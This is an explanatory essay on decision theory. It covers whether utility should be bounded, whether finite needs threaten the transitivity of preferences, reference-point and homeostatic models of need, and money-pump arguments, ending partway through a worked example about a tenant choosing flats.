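# Bounded and unbounded utility: the argument for transitivity, the St Petersburg game and Pascal's mugging

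## What it means for utility to be bounded, and what transitivity requires

Decision theory studies how an agent's preferences should fit together and how they should guide choice when the results of an act are uncertain. Its standard tool is the utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. Under the usual rule, the agent chooses the act with the highest utility on average. This rule does not limit how high the numbers can go, and philosophers and economists disagree about whether there should be a limit. Some hold that value is always relative to needs and that needs are finite, so it is a mistake to treat utility as something to accumulate without limit.

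In *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, Slote (1985) argued that a person with enough food, a sound house and good company is not irrational for declining to seek more. He was rejecting an assumption he thought the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick and the anti-utilitarian John Rawls shared, that it is irrational not to seek one's own greatest good. His examples of people who are not being irrational include an office worker in mid-afternoon, neither hungry nor full, who would enjoy a free snack from the refrigerator beside the desk but doesn't take it, and a fairy-tale hero who has one wish and asks for enough money to keep the family comfortable for life.

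The view that needs are finite raises two questions. The first is whether it undermines the standard argument that rational preferences must be transitive, meaning that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The second is whether it is coherent to maximise a utility that has no upper bound. Both answers depend on the meaning of "utility", which has changed over time.

### Preference, utility and gambles

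For Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Sidgwick, utility was pleasure or happiness. Contemporary decision theorists typically use it as a measure of preference, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. A person who would rather give money to charity than spend it on lavish dinners therefore gets more utility from giving, even if it brings them less pleasure. Maximising utility in this sense means choosing in line with one's preferences, and it doesn't involve hoarding. If someone prefers a modest life to any other, their utility function assigns that life the highest value. The complaint about piling up utility therefore applies to the older meaning of the word and would have to be restated to apply to the modern one.

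The restatement requires a few definitions. An outcome, as Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defines it, is a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. A prospect is a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities; "gamble" and "lottery" mean the same. A preference is a comparative judgement that one option is more desirable than another. The expected utility of a prospect is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability:

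EU = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

Suppose the chance of rain is 0.6. A walker assigns a utility of 5 to staying dry with an umbrella to carry, 0 to getting wet, and 10 to staying dry with free hands. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

Why should anyone rank gambles by this particular sum? The best-known answer is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It starts from four conditions on preferences between prospects:

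- Completeness: of any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent who finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, finds A at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then a gamble that gives B with some probability, and otherwise C, is at least as good as the same gamble with A in place of B.

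An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when the agent can be represented as maximising the expected value of some utility function. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) proves this in Lean 4, theorem-proving software that checks each step of the proof.

Each condition has its critics. Continuity implies that a person would accept some small enough risk of death for ten dollars. This can sound absurd, but people do cross the street to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Independence conflicts with a common pattern of preferences that the economist Maurice Allais described. Many people prefer $2,400 for sure to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Yet the second pair of options is just the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from each option.

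The basic theorem has no bearing on whether utility has an upper bound. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), like Li's, assumes a finite number of outcomes, and any finite list of numbers has a largest member. The question of a bound arises only when outcomes can grow without limit, for example in years of life, people saved or wealth.

### What a ceiling on utility amounts to

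Von Neumann and Morgenstern also showed how to measure utility, which helps clarify what a bound on utility can and cannot mean. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and that of Cardiff at 1. If the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary. If we had chosen 1 for Amsterdam and 5 for Cardiff, Bangkok would have a utility of 4, and every recommendation would be the same. Preferences determine everything about utility except the size of the unit and the position of zero, which we choose much as we do for temperature scales.

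The height of a utility function's ceiling has no meaning, because multiplying every value by 1,000 turns a ceiling of 1 into a ceiling of 1,000 without changing the agent's preferences. Such rescaling cannot add or remove a ceiling, but whether there is one shows up only in choices between gambles. For example, if x is the amount of some good, log x grows without limit as x increases, while x/(x + 10) never reaches 1. Both functions rise whenever x rises, so they rank all sure amounts identically, and no choice between sure amounts could reveal which of them an agent has.

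Bounded and unbounded utility functions can lead to different choices about gambles. Suppose an agent has 1,000 units and can exchange them for a 9-in-10 chance of a larger prize and a 1-in-10 chance of a single unit. If the agent's utility is log x (to base 10), which is unbounded, the 1,000 units are worth 3 and the single unit is worth 0, so the agent accepts once the prize exceeds about 2,154 units. If its utility is x/(x + 10), which is bounded, the 1,000 units are worth 0.990. The gamble is worth less than 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.091 = 0.909 however large the prize, so the agent always declines. Even if the chance of winning falls to one in a million, the agent with logarithmic utility still accepts if the prize is greater than a one followed by three million zeros.

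Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, define recklessness as the view that any sure good, however great, is worse than an arbitrarily small chance of some large enough finite good. They state that an agent who maximises expected value is reckless if and only if value has no upper bound. If value has no upper bound, then for any sure payoff and any positive probability p, there is a prize worth more than 1/p times as much as that payoff. A chance p of winning that prize therefore has a higher expected value than the sure payoff. The proof of the converse is similar.

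Whether a ceiling on utility means anything more than this depends on a disagreement that Beckstead and Thomas mention in a note. Some philosophers believe there are facts about how much better one outcome is than another, independent of any gamble, so "value is bounded" can be a claim about goodness itself. Others think "how much better" is at best ambiguous until choices under risk give it a definite sense, so the claim only describes a pattern of choices. Under both views, a ceiling on utility is not a limit on how much pleasure a person can feel.

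### Four claims about having enough

"Needs are finite" can express at least four claims about utility, and writers often conflate them. The table gives a simple formula for each claim and the utility it gives for 10, 100 and 1,000 units of a good. In the formula with a reference point r, a shortfall below r counts double.

| Claim | Formula | 10 units | 100 units | 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
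| Diminishing but unbounded | log x (base 10) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Bounded but always rising | x/(x + k), with k = 10 | 0.500 | 0.909 | 0.990 |
| Flat past a threshold | min(x, n), with n = 100 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Measured from a moving reference point, now at r = 100 | x − r above r, 2(x − r) below it | −180 | 0 | 900 |
| The same, after the reference point has moved to r = 1,000 | as above | −1,980 | −1,800 | 0 |

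Diminishing utility is the oldest and least controversial of these claims. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that each further ducat is worth less to a person the richer that person is, which is why a rich man may sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000 and a pauper may not. But utility can diminish in this way and still have no upper limit. If utility is log x, every tenfold increase in x adds one more unit. The forum post *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* argues for bounded utility partly from introspection. When the author imagines improving a utopia, each further change seems to help less, whereas the post says that unbounded utility would keep the gains similar in size. But the gains from equal additions shrink both on log x, which is unbounded, and on x/(x + 10), which stays below 1, so shrinking gains don't show that utility is bounded. A commenter on the post also points out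 that unbounded utility is not the same as infinite utility. For example, log x has no upper limit, but it is finite for every finite positive x.

An agent whose utility function is bounded but always rising still wants more at every level, and would accept a free extra unit even if it already had a million. The bound affects how much risk the agent will take to get more. Satiation is the much stronger claim that utility stops rising past some threshold, above which the agent is indifferent to getting more. Objections to satiation are often published as objections to bounded utility in general, but they have much less force against a function that keeps rising towards its bound.

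Slote's moderate people fit none of these formulas. Slote specifies that his fairy-tale hero can admit that more money would make him better off, yet the hero asks for less. In another case, a man sells his house for a merely satisfactory price, and Slote stipulates that he is not so rich that extra money would be practically meaningless to him. Economists call settling for enough "satisficing", but Slote's version goes further than theirs. His agents turn down what they concede to be better even when it is readily available, whereas an agent with flat utility would not consider the extra money better. Slote rejects the rule that one must choose what one judges best, and no choice of utility curve will settle whether he is right. "Enough" can also mean different things, and Hurka (2014), in *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, distinguishes outcomes above an absolute threshold of goodness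 from outcomes reasonably close to the best that the agent could bring about.

Utility can also be measured from a reference point, which is the level, such as current wealth, a need or a target, from which an outcome counts as a gain or a shortfall. In the table, 100 units are worth 0 to someone who expects 100 and −1,800 to someone who has come to need 1,000. The formula has no ceiling, because each further unit adds 2 below the reference point and 1 anywhere above it. Its distinctive feature is that the numbers change when the reference point does, which matters a great deal for transitivity.

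### Why one fixed function always gives transitive preferences

Suppose an agent ranks options by a single function u, so that it prefers A to B exactly when u(A) > u(B). If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then u(A) > u(B) and u(B) > u(C). "Greater than" is transitive among numbers, so u(A) > u(C), and the agent prefers A to C. The same reasoning covers ties, and it covers gambles if we replace u with expected utility. The proof doesn't depend on the size of the numbers, so it holds for log x, x/(x + 10) and min(x, 100), and for the reference-point formula as long as r stays fixed.

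Bounded utility is therefore compatible with transitivity. A person whose wants are modest, or even fully satisfied, has transitive preferences if one fixed function describes those preferences. For a finite set of options, a utility function that represents the preferences exists if and only if they are complete and transitive. Anyone who wants to show that finite needs make intransitive preferences reasonable has to drop the assumption of a single fixed function, and there are two well-developed ways to do so.

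One way to represent intransitive preferences is to assign numbers to the differences between options instead of to the options themselves. *Rational Intransitive Preferences* (Baumann 2022) gives the example of Fred, who is choosing lunch: pizza for $2, spaghetti for $4 or saltimbocca for $6. A $2 difference in price barely matters to him, but a $4 difference does. Going from pizza to spaghetti, Fred gains 0.3 in taste and loses 0.001 in money, a net advantage of 0.299. Going from spaghetti to saltimbocca has the same net advantage. Going from saltimbocca back to pizza, he loses 0.6 in taste but gains 0.799 in money, a net advantage of 0.199. Fred therefore prefers spaghetti to pizza, saltimbocca to spaghetti, and pizza to saltimbocca, and no assignment of one number to each meal could represent these preferences.

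Baumann considers Fred rational. The philosopher John Broome would object that the desirability of a fully described option should not depend on what it is compared with. Either way, Fred's preferences are circular because a price difference matters far more to him when it doubles, not because of satiety. Baumann distinguishes this effect from the diminishing utility of money.

The other way is to let the reference point move. This does no harm when there is only one good, because more of it counts as a gain from any reference point, but it can do harm when there are two. Munro and Sugden (2001), in *On the theory of reference-dependent preferences*, construct an example from three bundles: x has 1 unit of the first good and 3 of the second, y has 2 of each, and z has 3 of the first and 1 of the second. The values they assign to gains and losses determine how the agent evaluates each bundle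 from each starting point.

| Agent now holds | Utility of x | Utility of y | Utility of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 2 | −5 |
| y | −4 | 0 | 2 |
| z | 3 | −4 | 0 |

Each row is a transitive ranking. But if each new holding becomes the reference point, an agent who holds x will swap it for y, then y for z, and then z for x. Munro and Sugden knew of no evidence that real consumers trade in such cycles, and their own theory includes a condition that rules these cycles out.

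Measuring value from a need can lead to intransitive choices but doesn't have to, since other theories of reference dependence also avoid circles. Blow and Crawford (2023), in *Meaningful Theorems*, note that preferences over changes can be as complete and transitive as preferences over levels. In Kőszegi and Rabin's *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (2006), the agent's expectations are the reference point, and when nothing is uncertain, the model predicts the same choices as ordinary utility theory. Charles-Cadogan (2026), in *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility with Dispersion and Attenuation*, keeps completeness, transitivity and continuity as axioms and weakens independence instead.

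The usual argument for transitivity is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable by the agent's preferences, that leaves the agent paying for something they could have kept for free. The argument assumes that the agent will pay to get what they prefer. In Gustafsson's formulation, an agent who strictly prefers one option to another must still prefer it when it is made slightly worse, for instance by a small enough fee. A defender of finite needs might deny this, arguing that a contented person can prefer one thing to another and yet be unwilling to give up anything to get it. A ceiling on utility does not itself make preferences intransitive, so if finite needs threaten transitivity, they do so by removing a premise of this kind from the argument.

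## Formal models that measure utility from a point of need

The idea that value depends on need is older than modern utility theory. Formal models of this idea differ on whether the point of need stays fixed when the agent acquires something, which determines whether preferences can form a cycle.

### Necessary and superfluous money

In 1777 the French naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon published an early economic account of having enough, which Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca (2010) translated into English in *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon’s ‘Essays on Moral Arithmetic’*. Buffon divided income into necessary income, which people must spend to go on living as they always have, and superfluous income, which can bring them new pleasures. The dividing line depends on a person's social rank. In a letter of 1730 Buffon put the necessary income of a nobleman at ten thousand pounds and that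 of a peasant at five hundred.

No single utility function fits everything Buffon went on to say about superfluous money. He wrote that past certain limits more money cannot add to happiness, so that a man with an income of a hundred thousand million would be no happier than with a thousand million. Economists call this satiation and have since looked for it in income surveys. Hey and colleagues therefore count Buffon, with the mathematician Gabriel Cramer, among those who put a ceiling on utility. But Buffon also gave a general rule by which doubling a fortune always multiplies its value by 9/5. Under this rule, a man with 160,000 pounds has 16 times the money of a man with 10,000 and about 10.5 times the benefit. Each extra pound adds less utility than the last, but there is no ceiling, and twenty doublings multiply utility by about 127,000. Buffon chose the ratio to make a coin-tossing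 gamble with an infinite expected prize worth five écus, rather than by measuring anyone's happiness. Five écus was close to the average prize in 2,048 rounds of the game for which he had a child toss the coin.

Buffon also described a moving reference point. He thought that habit creates needs, and that people who come into money tend to raise their standard of living until luxuries become necessities. His essay therefore supports three of the four claims about having enough: that utility diminishes, that it goes flat, and that people measure it from a shifting level.

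He treated the loss of necessary income as a different kind of loss. In his view, people feel it "infinitely", and no hope of gain, however great, can make up for risking a considerable part of that income. Read literally, this means that any improvement in necessities outranks any quantity of luxuries, and luxuries matter only in choosing between options that are equal in necessities. Economists call such a ranking lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way.

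A lexicographic ranking is complete and transitive, so a hierarchy of needs is compatible with transitivity. It violates continuity, however, and if the amounts of necessities and luxuries can both vary smoothly, no utility function can represent it. Each level of necessities would need its own interval of utilities, running from the fewest luxuries at that level to the most, and no two intervals could overlap. Each interval would contain a different fraction, so there could be no more levels than fractions. But the fractions can be numbered one by one, and a smoothly varying amount has too many levels for that. An agent with such a ranking therefore has no utility function that could be bounded or unbounded.

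### Gains and losses from customary wealth

In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz proposed measuring utility from a person's customary wealth. Scholten and Read describe the informal survey behind the proposal in *Anomalies to Markowitz’s Hypothesis and a Prospect-Theoretical Interpretation*. Markowitz's respondents preferred a 1-in-10 chance of $1 to 10 cents for sure, but they preferred $1 million for sure to a 1-in-10 chance of $10 million. Their preferences reversed for losses, where they would rather lose 10 cents for sure than face a 1-in-10 chance of losing $1, but would rather face a 1-in-10 chance of losing $10 million than lose $1 million for sure. To fit these answers, Markowitz used a utility curve that steepens over small gains and flattens over large ones, and does the same for losses. According to a talk abstract from the Oxford Mathematical Institute, he also assumed that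 utility is bounded above and below.

The survey answers don't require that assumption. If current wealth has a utility of 0, preferring the sure million shows only that $10 million has less than ten times the utility of $1 million. This is also true of a utility curve that grows like a square root over large gains, which has no upper limit. The answers would indicate an upper limit only if respondents preferred the sure sum to a 1-in-10 chance of any prize, however large. Markowitz's questions couldn't test this because the prize was always ten times the sure sum.

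Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979, also measures outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point. Losses count for more than equal gains, and each additional unit of gain or loss matters less the further the outcome already is from the reference point. In 1992 they proposed a formula in which the value of a gain x is x raised to a power between 0 and 1, and losses follow a similar curve multiplied by a number greater than 1. The value of a gain therefore grows without limit as x grows, so this version of the theory supports diminishing utility and a reference point but not a ceiling.

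Better data confirming Markowitz's pattern would not show that utility is bounded. Scholten and Read show that prospect theory can reproduce the pattern only if doubling a large gain increases its value by a smaller proportion than doubling a small one. The power formula lacks this property, but a logarithmic curve has it and is also unbounded.

### Need as distance from a set point

Neuroscience supplies a more literal model of a finite need. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start from the fact that the body keeps variables such as glucose and temperature close to set points. Let h₁, h₂ and so on be the current values of these variables, which together make up the body's state H, and let s₁, s₂ and so on be their set points. The drive D is a measure of how far the body is from where it should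 be:

D(H) = (|s₁ − h₁|ⁿ + |s₂ − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The reward from an outcome K, which moves the body from state H to state H + K, is the fall in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

With m and n both equal to 2, drive is straight-line distance. Suppose an animal is 3 units short of energy and 4 units short of water. Its drive is the square root of 9 + 16, which is 5. If it eats first, a meal that restores its energy lowers the drive to 4, for a reward of 1, and a drink that restores its water then gives a reward of 4. If it drinks first, the drink gives a reward of 2 and the meal a reward of 3. The meal is worth three times as much when the animal is no longer thirsty, but the two rewards add up to 5 in either order.

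Keramati and Gutkin choose exponents with n greater than m and m greater than 1, which lets the model match several facts about animal behaviour. Food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal, hunger suppresses interest in sex, and animals avoid risk, because a rare large deviation raises drive more than frequent small ones. These relations hold below the set point. Above it, further food or water increases the deviation and so counts as a punishment. Utility, the negative of drive, therefore reaches its maximum of 0 at the set point and falls on both sides.

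This structure rules out cycles. Suppose the body passes through the states H₀, H₁, H₂ and H₃. The total reward is

[D(H₀) − D(H₁)] + [D(H₁) − D(H₂)] + [D(H₂) − D(H₃)] = D(H₀) − D(H₃)

Each intermediate drive appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so it cancels. This holds for any number of steps, so the total reward depends only on the starting and final states. If the body ends where it began, the total is zero. A preference cycle would need every step to bring a positive reward and the last step to return the body to its starting state. This is impossible because positive numbers cannot add up to zero. Keramati and Gutkin compare drive to height on a hill, where a walker on a round trip climbs exactly as far as they descend.

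The cancellation is exact only if a reward counts equally whenever it comes. Keramati and Gutkin's main model discounts later rewards, as does a 2024 extension, *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*. If each step's delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, an animal that goes from a drive of 10 to 0 and back again collects 10 − 9 = 1. Repeating this loop forever yields about 5.3 in total, less than the 10 it would collect by reaching the set point and staying there. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, with discounting, the behaviour that collects the most reward is always the behaviour that keeps deviations from the set point smallest over time. Without discounting, two routes between the same states would have equal value even if one took the animal close to death, and this is how they explain why animals discount at all.

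A more serious exception arises when the agent is wrong about what will meet its need. Animals judge food and drink by taste and smell, before the body has absorbed anything. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin model, thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water by mouth but not for the same amount of water delivered straight into the stomach. Their model therefore bases reward on the estimated effect of an outcome, while the body's state changes by the actual effect. Saccharin tastes nourishing but contains no calories. Each sip brings a reward and leaves the body's state unchanged, so the animal can collect a positive reward around a closed loop as often as it likes, which a fixed need rules out only if the agent's estimates are accurate.

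### When the need moves with each acquisition

Now suppose that a person needs three units each of food, rest and company, and can have any one of three ways of life.

| Way of life | Food | Rest | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| y | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| z | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The three lives are equally good when measured by their distance from the fixed need. Each meets one need in full, falls one unit short on another and two units short on the third, so moving between them brings no reward. But suppose the person judges every option by whichever need their present life meets worst. In life x, they most lack company, and y has more of it, so they prefer y. In y, they most lack food, so they prefer z. In z, they most lack rest, so they prefer x. Each change is an improvement by the standard they use at the time, yet three changes bring them back to x. The cycle arises because their standard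 changes with the life they are living. It doesn't require unlimited wants, since no need exceeds three units.

Having swapped x for y, this person would gladly swap back. People in experiments tend instead to keep what they have. Munro and Sugden cite a study in which the economist Jack Knetsch gave some people coffee mugs and others chocolate bars, then offered each of them an exchange a few minutes later. Many declined. A few minutes of ownership had shifted their reference point in a way that made them less willing to trade.

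Reluctance to give things up makes cycles less likely without excluding them. In Munro and Sugden's own cycle, which runs from 1 unit of one good and 3 of another, through 2 of each, to 3 and 1, the agent never wants to reverse a swap it has just made. The values behind that example show how the cycle arises all the same:

| Swap | Change in the first good | Change in the second good | Net value |
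|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) for (2, 2) | one gained: +12 | one lost: −10 | +2 |
| (2, 2) for (3, 1) | one gained: +12 | one lost: −10 | +2 |
| (3, 1) for (1, 3) | two lost: −14 | two gained: +17 | +3 |

Losing one unit of the first good would lower utility by 13, and losing two at once lowers it by only 14. The agent can therefore return to the start through a single large loss that is little worse than a small one. This example relies on prospect theory's assumption that each further loss matters less than the last, which Kahneman and Tversky used to explain why people gamble to avoid a loss. Munro and Sugden point out that the assumption plays no part in explaining the observed choices between bundles of goods, and they build their own theory without it.

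How quickly a person could complete a cycle depends on what sets their reference point. Munro and Sugden distinguish what a person currently owns from what they are used to consuming. Someone who buys a newspaper every morning arrives at the news-stand without one, so the paper is a gain relative to what they own, but going without it is a loss relative to what they usually consume. Buffon's necessary income depends on what a person is used to. Such a standard takes months or years to adjust when circumstances change, so a cycle would take a large part of a lifetime, if it were completed at all.

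### Conditions that rule out cycles

Munro and Sugden's condition is that if an agent who holds x would reach y through a series of swaps, each acceptable given what the agent holds at the time, then the agent must not strictly prefer x to y once holding y. In the 2003 published version, they describe this and a continuity requirement as the only restrictions they add to conventional assumptions about preferences from any one reference point. An agent who meets the condition cannot be exploited through a circle of trades.

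The condition simply forbids the cycles, so it is worth asking whether preferences can satisfy it and still depend on a reference point. Munro and Sugden answer with a family of formulas. In one simple member of the family, an agent who holds r₁ of the first good and r₂ of the second scores a bundle of a and b as the fourth root of r₁ × a plus the fourth root of r₂ × b. Applied to the same three bundles, it gives these scores:

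| Agent now holds | Score of (1, 3) | Score of (2, 2) | Score of (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 2.73 | 2.75 | 2.63 |
| (2, 2) | 2.75 | 2.83 | 2.75 |
| (3, 1) | 2.63 | 2.75 | 2.73 |

The scores change with the holding, but the agent moves to the middle bundle from either end and stays there. This is because every swap the agent strictly prefers raises √a + √b, which does not depend on the holding. Although the reference point moves, this fixed scale rules out cycles, just as drive does in the homeostatic model.

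This connection holds more generally. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2013) studies preferences that change with the agent's situation. He calls them adaptive if, roughly, they lean towards whatever the agent has become used to. According to his theorems, adaptive preferences never allow a circular series of improvements, and whenever there are no such circles, a fixed function ranks one situation above another if a series of improvements leads from the second to the first. A defender of finite needs cannot use this result unchanged, because it assumes that the agent always wants more of something (non-satiation). Munro and Sugden likewise assume that a larger bundle is always better.

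In Charles-Cadogan's July 2026 theory of reference-dependent utility, each lottery determines its own reference point, which divides its prizes into gains and losses. The reference point doesn't depend on what the agent currently holds, so nothing the agent acquires can change the ranking of the remaining options. The weight on losses also varies between lotteries. It depends on the ratio between the marginal utilities of a loss and a gain, and it shrinks as the prizes spread further apart.

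The theory assumes transitivity, so it can't show that rational preferences must be transitive. It also has no bearing on whether utility is bounded, because Charles-Cadogan confines prizes to an interval with a largest and a smallest member, and any continuous utility function on such an interval has a maximum.

### From finite needs to a bounded total

The argument that finite needs put a ceiling on utility holds for a fixed list of needs. If a person has ten needs and meeting each in full adds at most 1 to their utility, the total cannot exceed 10. But if the person can keep acquiring and meeting new needs, each worth 1, the total will eventually pass any number. The total can also grow without limit if it covers more and more people, each with a utility between 0 and 1, or more and more years of one life.

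A defender might reply that human nature fixes the list of needs and that only the ways of meeting them multiply. People have always needed company, for example, and the telephone is just another way to get it. A fixed list would limit how well off one person can be at one time, but not the number of people or years.

It also matters whether past gains still count toward total utility after the reference point moves. Markowitz's utility is bounded for any one level of customary wealth, but someone whose customary wealth keeps rising could enjoy an equally large gain every year. Some such agents would never have enough. Munro and Sugden observe that if only changes matter, an agent who willingly trades some of one good for another will want to make the same trade again once the reference point has caught up, and will continue until none of the first good is left.

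Counting only shortfalls gives utility an upper bound. In the homeostatic model without discounting, an animal's total reward can never exceed its initial drive, no matter how long it lives, because each return of hunger cancels the reward from an earlier meal. If we score a life by its total deviation from the set point, the best possible score is zero, however long the life. Adding more satisfied people also leaves the total at zero. But the total has no lower bound, since every additional person or year in deprivation lowers it by a similar amount. An agent who maximised such a total would accept any fixed harm to avoid an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one.

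Bounding the total both above and below requires a further premise about how to add up needs, people or years. One option is to give each addition a fixed fraction of the weight of the one before. With a fraction of 0.9, the sum 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … never exceeds 10. Keramati and Gutkin's discounting has this form, but they use it because it leads an animal to its set point by the shortest route, which is no reason to give less weight to people born later. Another option is to apply a bounded function to the total. If S is the number of people whose needs are fully met and the value of the outcome is S/(S + 10), the value stays below 1 for any population. The first person then adds about 0.09 and the thousandth about 0.00001, although both have finite needs that are fully met.

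## Trading in circles: the money pump against an agent with finite needs

Some models of need allow circular preferences and others rule them out, but neither kind shows whether such preferences are irrational. The usual argument that they are irrational comes from an example that Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published in 1955. In it, a university administrator sells a job offer back to the person who already had it.

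### The dean's three offers

*Money-Pump Arguments* opens with a version in which an academic holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. The alternatives are B, an associate professorship at $5,500, and C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in prestige costs only $500. But they prefer C to A, because C pays $1,000 more. The dean charges $20 to swap A for C, $20 to swap C for B, and $20 to swap B for A. The academic now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the trades.

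One payment is enough to make the point. Suppose the first two swaps are free and the academic pays only for the last. If A− stands for contract A minus a small sum, the academic ends up with A− when they could have kept A. To conclude that their preferences are irrational, a defender of the argument needs these premises:

- The preferences are strict and stay the same throughout the trades.
- The agent prefers A to A−, so the payment is a real loss.
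- The agent prefers A− to B, so the payment is too small to reverse the preference for A.
- At each offer, the agent chooses by its preferences among the outcomes still within reach.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
- Preferences are irrational if they would force the agent into an irrational choice in any possible situation, however unlikely.

Because of the last premise, it doesn't matter that few people meet such a dean. The first premise excludes some ordinary behaviour that looks like a money pump. A person who buys breakfast every morning keeps paying and getting hungry again, but each breakfast meets a new need. The premise also excludes people whose point of need moves with each acquisition, since their preferences change between trades. Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in revising one's preferences.

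### Seeing the loss coming

In 1986 the philosopher Frederic Schick objected that a person who sees where the trades are leading can refuse them. The money pump argument is only fair if the agent knows the whole scheme in advance, since anyone can lose money to someone who knows more. Such an agent can reason backwards from the last offer, where it would trade B for A−. Trading C for B at the previous offer would therefore lead to A−, so the agent would refuse and keep C, which it prefers. Since accepting the first offer leads to C, which the agent prefers to A, it makes that one free trade and then stops.

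Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, answers with a more persistent exploiter, who makes three offers in all and repeats any offer that the agent refuses. The agent's final holding then depends only on how many swaps it accepts: A after none, C after one, B after two and A− after three. The agent will accept the third offer whatever it holds, because one more swap always brings something it prefers. Foreseeing this, it will also accept the second. Accepting the first offer therefore leads to three swaps and A−, while refusing it leads to two swaps and B. The agent prefers A− to B, so it accepts every offer and ends up paying for the A it started with.

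This reasoning requires the agent to predict that it would choose rationally even after refusing an offer it should have accepted, but someone who has just acted irrationally might expect to do so again.

Dougherty's *A Deluxe Money Pump* avoids such predictions. Jones prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate, and she owns a pint of each. She can swap vanilla and a little money for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. Each swap gets her a pint she likes better than the one she gives up, whatever she does about the other two offers. She accepts all three and ends up with the same three pints and less money.

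The argument works only if Jones ranks the flavours the same way however much ice cream she has. Dougherty concedes that it fails against Smith, who has circular preferences over single pints but transitive preferences when holding two or more. People with finite needs are often like Smith, because what they want next depends on what they already have. Dougherty also has to assume that accepting one offer has no causal effect on later choices.

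Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, need neither assumption. Their exploiter first asks the agent to pay a small sum to keep A. If the agent refuses, the exploiter offers to swap A for B, and if the agent refuses again, to swap A for C. Accepting any offer ends the trading. At the last offer, the agent would take C over A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and the agent would take B. The first is then a choice between A− and B, so the agent pays. Because every recommended choice ends the trading, the agent never has to count on choosing sensibly after a mistake. Gustafsson builds on this version, the Upfront Money Pump, in *Money-Pump Arguments*.

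Rabinowicz has nonetheless doubted that being open to exploitation proves anyone irrational. Suppose you expect someone to brainwash you tomorrow into doubting a claim for which you have good evidence. You are right not to trust the probability you will assign to it tomorrow, yet a bookmaker can offer you one set of bets today and another tomorrow that together guarantee a loss. But the loss here comes from a fault you expect in your future self. An agent with circular preferences can't explain its loss that way, because it loses money even though its preferences stay the same throughout.

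### A tenant with more money than they need

A defender of finite needs can accept the reasoning about foresight but object to the premise that the payment is a loss. Yasgur (2007), in *money pump argument*, states that the agent prefers more money to less, and Rabinowicz makes a similar assumption. Economists often assume that preferences are monotone, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines as always preferring larger bundles of goods to smaller ones. But a person with enough money gives up nothing they value by paying out of the surplus. Gustafsson grants in a footnote that people who don't prefer having more money are not irrational to give it away.

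To see how far this objection goes, consider a tenant choosing between three flats.

| | Warmth | Light | Quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A | B | C |
| Middle | B | C | A |
| Worst | C | A | B |

The tenant prefers whichever of two flats is better on more criteria. A beats B on warmth and quiet, B beats C on warmth and light, and C beats A on light and quiet, so the preferences form a circle. Rabinowicz describes majority rules like this as one source of circular preferences.

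No overall utility function can represent circular preferences, so this tenant has no overall utility to be bounded or unbounded. A bound can apply only to one part of the comparison, such as the value of money. We can add that value to the advantage of one flat over another, as Baumann does with money and taste in Fred's lunches.

Suppose the tenant has 1,000 units of money. 900 units cover every need, and any money above that has no value to them. Each swap of flats costs the tenant one unit, and the exploiter offers C for A, then B for C, then A for B, and so on.

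| Swaps made | Flat | Money left | Money that has value to the tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 1,000 | 900 |
| 3 | A | 997 | 900 |
| 99 | A | 901 | 900 |
| 100 | C | 900 | 900 |
| 101 | B | 899 | 899 |
| 102 | A | 898 | 898 |

The objection is right for the first 100 swaps. After 33 full rounds the tenant is back in flat A, 99 units poorer and no worse off by their own standards. After one more swap they are in flat C with every need still covered, and they prefer this to where they started.

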